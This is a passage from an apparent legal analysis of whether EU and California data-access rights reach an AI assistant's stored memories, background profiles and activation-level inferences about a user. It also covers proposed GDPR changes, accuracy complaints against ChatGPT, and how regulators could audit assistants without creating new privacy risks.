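### From a stored sentence to a passing belief

The table applies both laws to three forms that an inference about Alice's health could take.

| Form of the inference | Access in the EU | Access in California | What remains in dispute |
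|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the memory store | Yes | Yes, if the provider uses it to profile her | Whether a recorded estimate can be "inaccurate" |
| A profile rewritten in the background | Yes, for what the provider still holds | Yes, for what the provider still holds | Whether a summary is enough |
| A belief in activations during one answer | Unsettled | Unsettled | Whether the provider has anything to disclose |

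Loomba and Leong compare stored memory to a conventional database of personal information and contrast it with the opaque contents of a trained model. The right of access to a stored sentence applies even if the provider's export tool leaves it out, as ChatGPT's apparently now does with memory entries. The sentence may also be someone else's personal data. Under *Nowak*, the same information can relate to several people, so a memory about a user's pregnant wife relates to her as well as to the user. In principle she could ask to see it, but she would have to know or suspect that it existed, and the provider would have to work out that it was about her.

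A profile written in the background is also stored text. Creating it fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated analysis of a person's health, interests or behaviour. In *YS*, the Court accepted a full summary of the data in place of the original document. OpenAI says its memory summary leaves things out, so the summary would not meet even that standard by itself. Unlike the earlier law applied in *YS*, the GDPR expressly requires a copy of the data, which strengthens the case for disclosing the underlying text.

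Old versions of the profile are harder to obtain. If the system has overwritten the version behind the advice Alice wants to challenge, the provider may have nothing left to disclose. She could make requests at intervals, but she would still miss any version that was created and overwritten between requests.

None of these rulings concerned activations. The argument for disclosure starts from *Nowak*, because a belief that Alice is ill is linked to her by its content and may affect what she is offered. But if the provider does not save the activations, it has none to disclose when she asks. If it does save them, neither Alice nor the provider can read them without a decoder, which would produce new text that might be wrong.

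California's zip code example only partly helps the provider. The activations are short-lived, like the deleted zip code, but the assistant uses the belief to predict what Alice will want.

The provider probably has the stronger case on an ordinary access request. Its position is weaker if the belief led to an automated refusal of credit, because it would then have to explain how the system actually reached the result. If the provider ran a probe for illness and saved the reading, that would be a stored inference like any other.

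### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, information would count as personal data for an organization only if that organization could identify the person by means it was likely to use. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers in February to reject the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions.)

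The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (GDPR-OMNIBUS, *Data Privacy Ranking*). The Council must still negotiate the final text with the Parliament, so the current GDPR continues to apply.

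The narrower definition would probably make little difference to Alice, because a provider can identify logged-in users. It could matter more to people whom users mention in chats, because the provider may be unable to identify them.

Another change would affect whether providers may build user models at all. *AI*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, says the member states' text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". The text mentions the existing right to object, which noyb says would apply even without the mention. The group is campaigning against the clause, which could still be changed in the negotiations.

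The package also addresses abusive access requests. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the regulators support clearer rules but oppose treating a request as abusive because its purpose is something other than data protection. Research on stored memories has relied on records that users requested under the GDPR and donated, and providers could refuse such requests if they counted as abuse.

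### Regulators and complaints about accuracy

The EDPB's guidelines on access date from 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory feature, so regulators have to apply general principles to memory stores. Two well-known complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy concern what it tells anyone who asks about a person, not what it has inferred about its own user. In 2024 a public figure complained in Austria that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth, and in 2025 a Norwegian man complained that it had falsely said that he had murdered his children. Both raise the related question of whether a provider must correct a false statement that it does not store as a separate record.

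### What regulators and researchers would need

Alice's rights cover only her own data, which is not enough to show whether an assistant systematically treats ill people differently. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles regulators to all the personal data and other information they need for their work, and their staff must keep confidential information secret. The GDPR gives outside researchers no comparable power, so they depend on donated records, open models or a provider's cooperation.

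The Austrian case suggests how much an auditor might need. The Vienna court's expert wanted disclosure of the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that the woman could check her score, the expert also wanted other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it. The CJEU did not adopt this list as the standard for explaining a decision to an individual, but a regulator could use a similar one.

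To audit an assistant, a regulator would need the complete memory store and its history of changes, the context assembled for each answer, and the exact model version and settings. To measure how a memory influences the answers, the regulator would also need to rerun requests with only that memory changed.

The provider would not have to record every user's activations. Running the same model on the same context reproduces them almost exactly, so an auditor could generate them later for a small number of disputed answers. The provider would still have to keep old versions of its models and the relevant contexts, and a legal power to inspect what it already holds may not be enough to require this.

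### The audit as a new privacy risk

An audit can create the kind of record it is meant to control. Suppose a decoder reports that, while answering one question, an assistant inferred that Alice was ill. The inference was temporary, but the report can be stored, copied, leaked or demanded in a lawsuit. If the decoder is wrong, the audit has created a false health record. An audit covering hundreds of attributes would produce a more revealing profile than those in many memory stores.

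The Lithuanian judgment supports this objection by analogy. The CJEU warned that combining separate pieces of data can create a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life. It also required the data to be limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and asked whether less intrusive means would work as well. The ethics commission argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself, but the Court did not accept a lack of resources as a justification. A regulator could expect a similar response if it collected millions of real profiles because that was cheaper than designing a targeted test.

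Many audits, including tests of influence, can use invented people and test accounts. Real conversations are still needed to check how often an assistant forms such beliefs in ordinary use, but the auditor could work inside the provider's systems on a sample of volunteers' conversations and take away only totals.

If Alice wants to know what an assistant has concluded about her, the audit has to use her data. She could choose which subjects to examine, and the provider could show her the readout once and then delete it. The provider should keep the readout out of the memory store and the advertising system, because otherwise a decoder's guess could become a lasting part of her user model. Alice might need the readout as evidence in a complaint, so she could keep a copy, while the provider kept only a record that the audit took place and which model version it examined.
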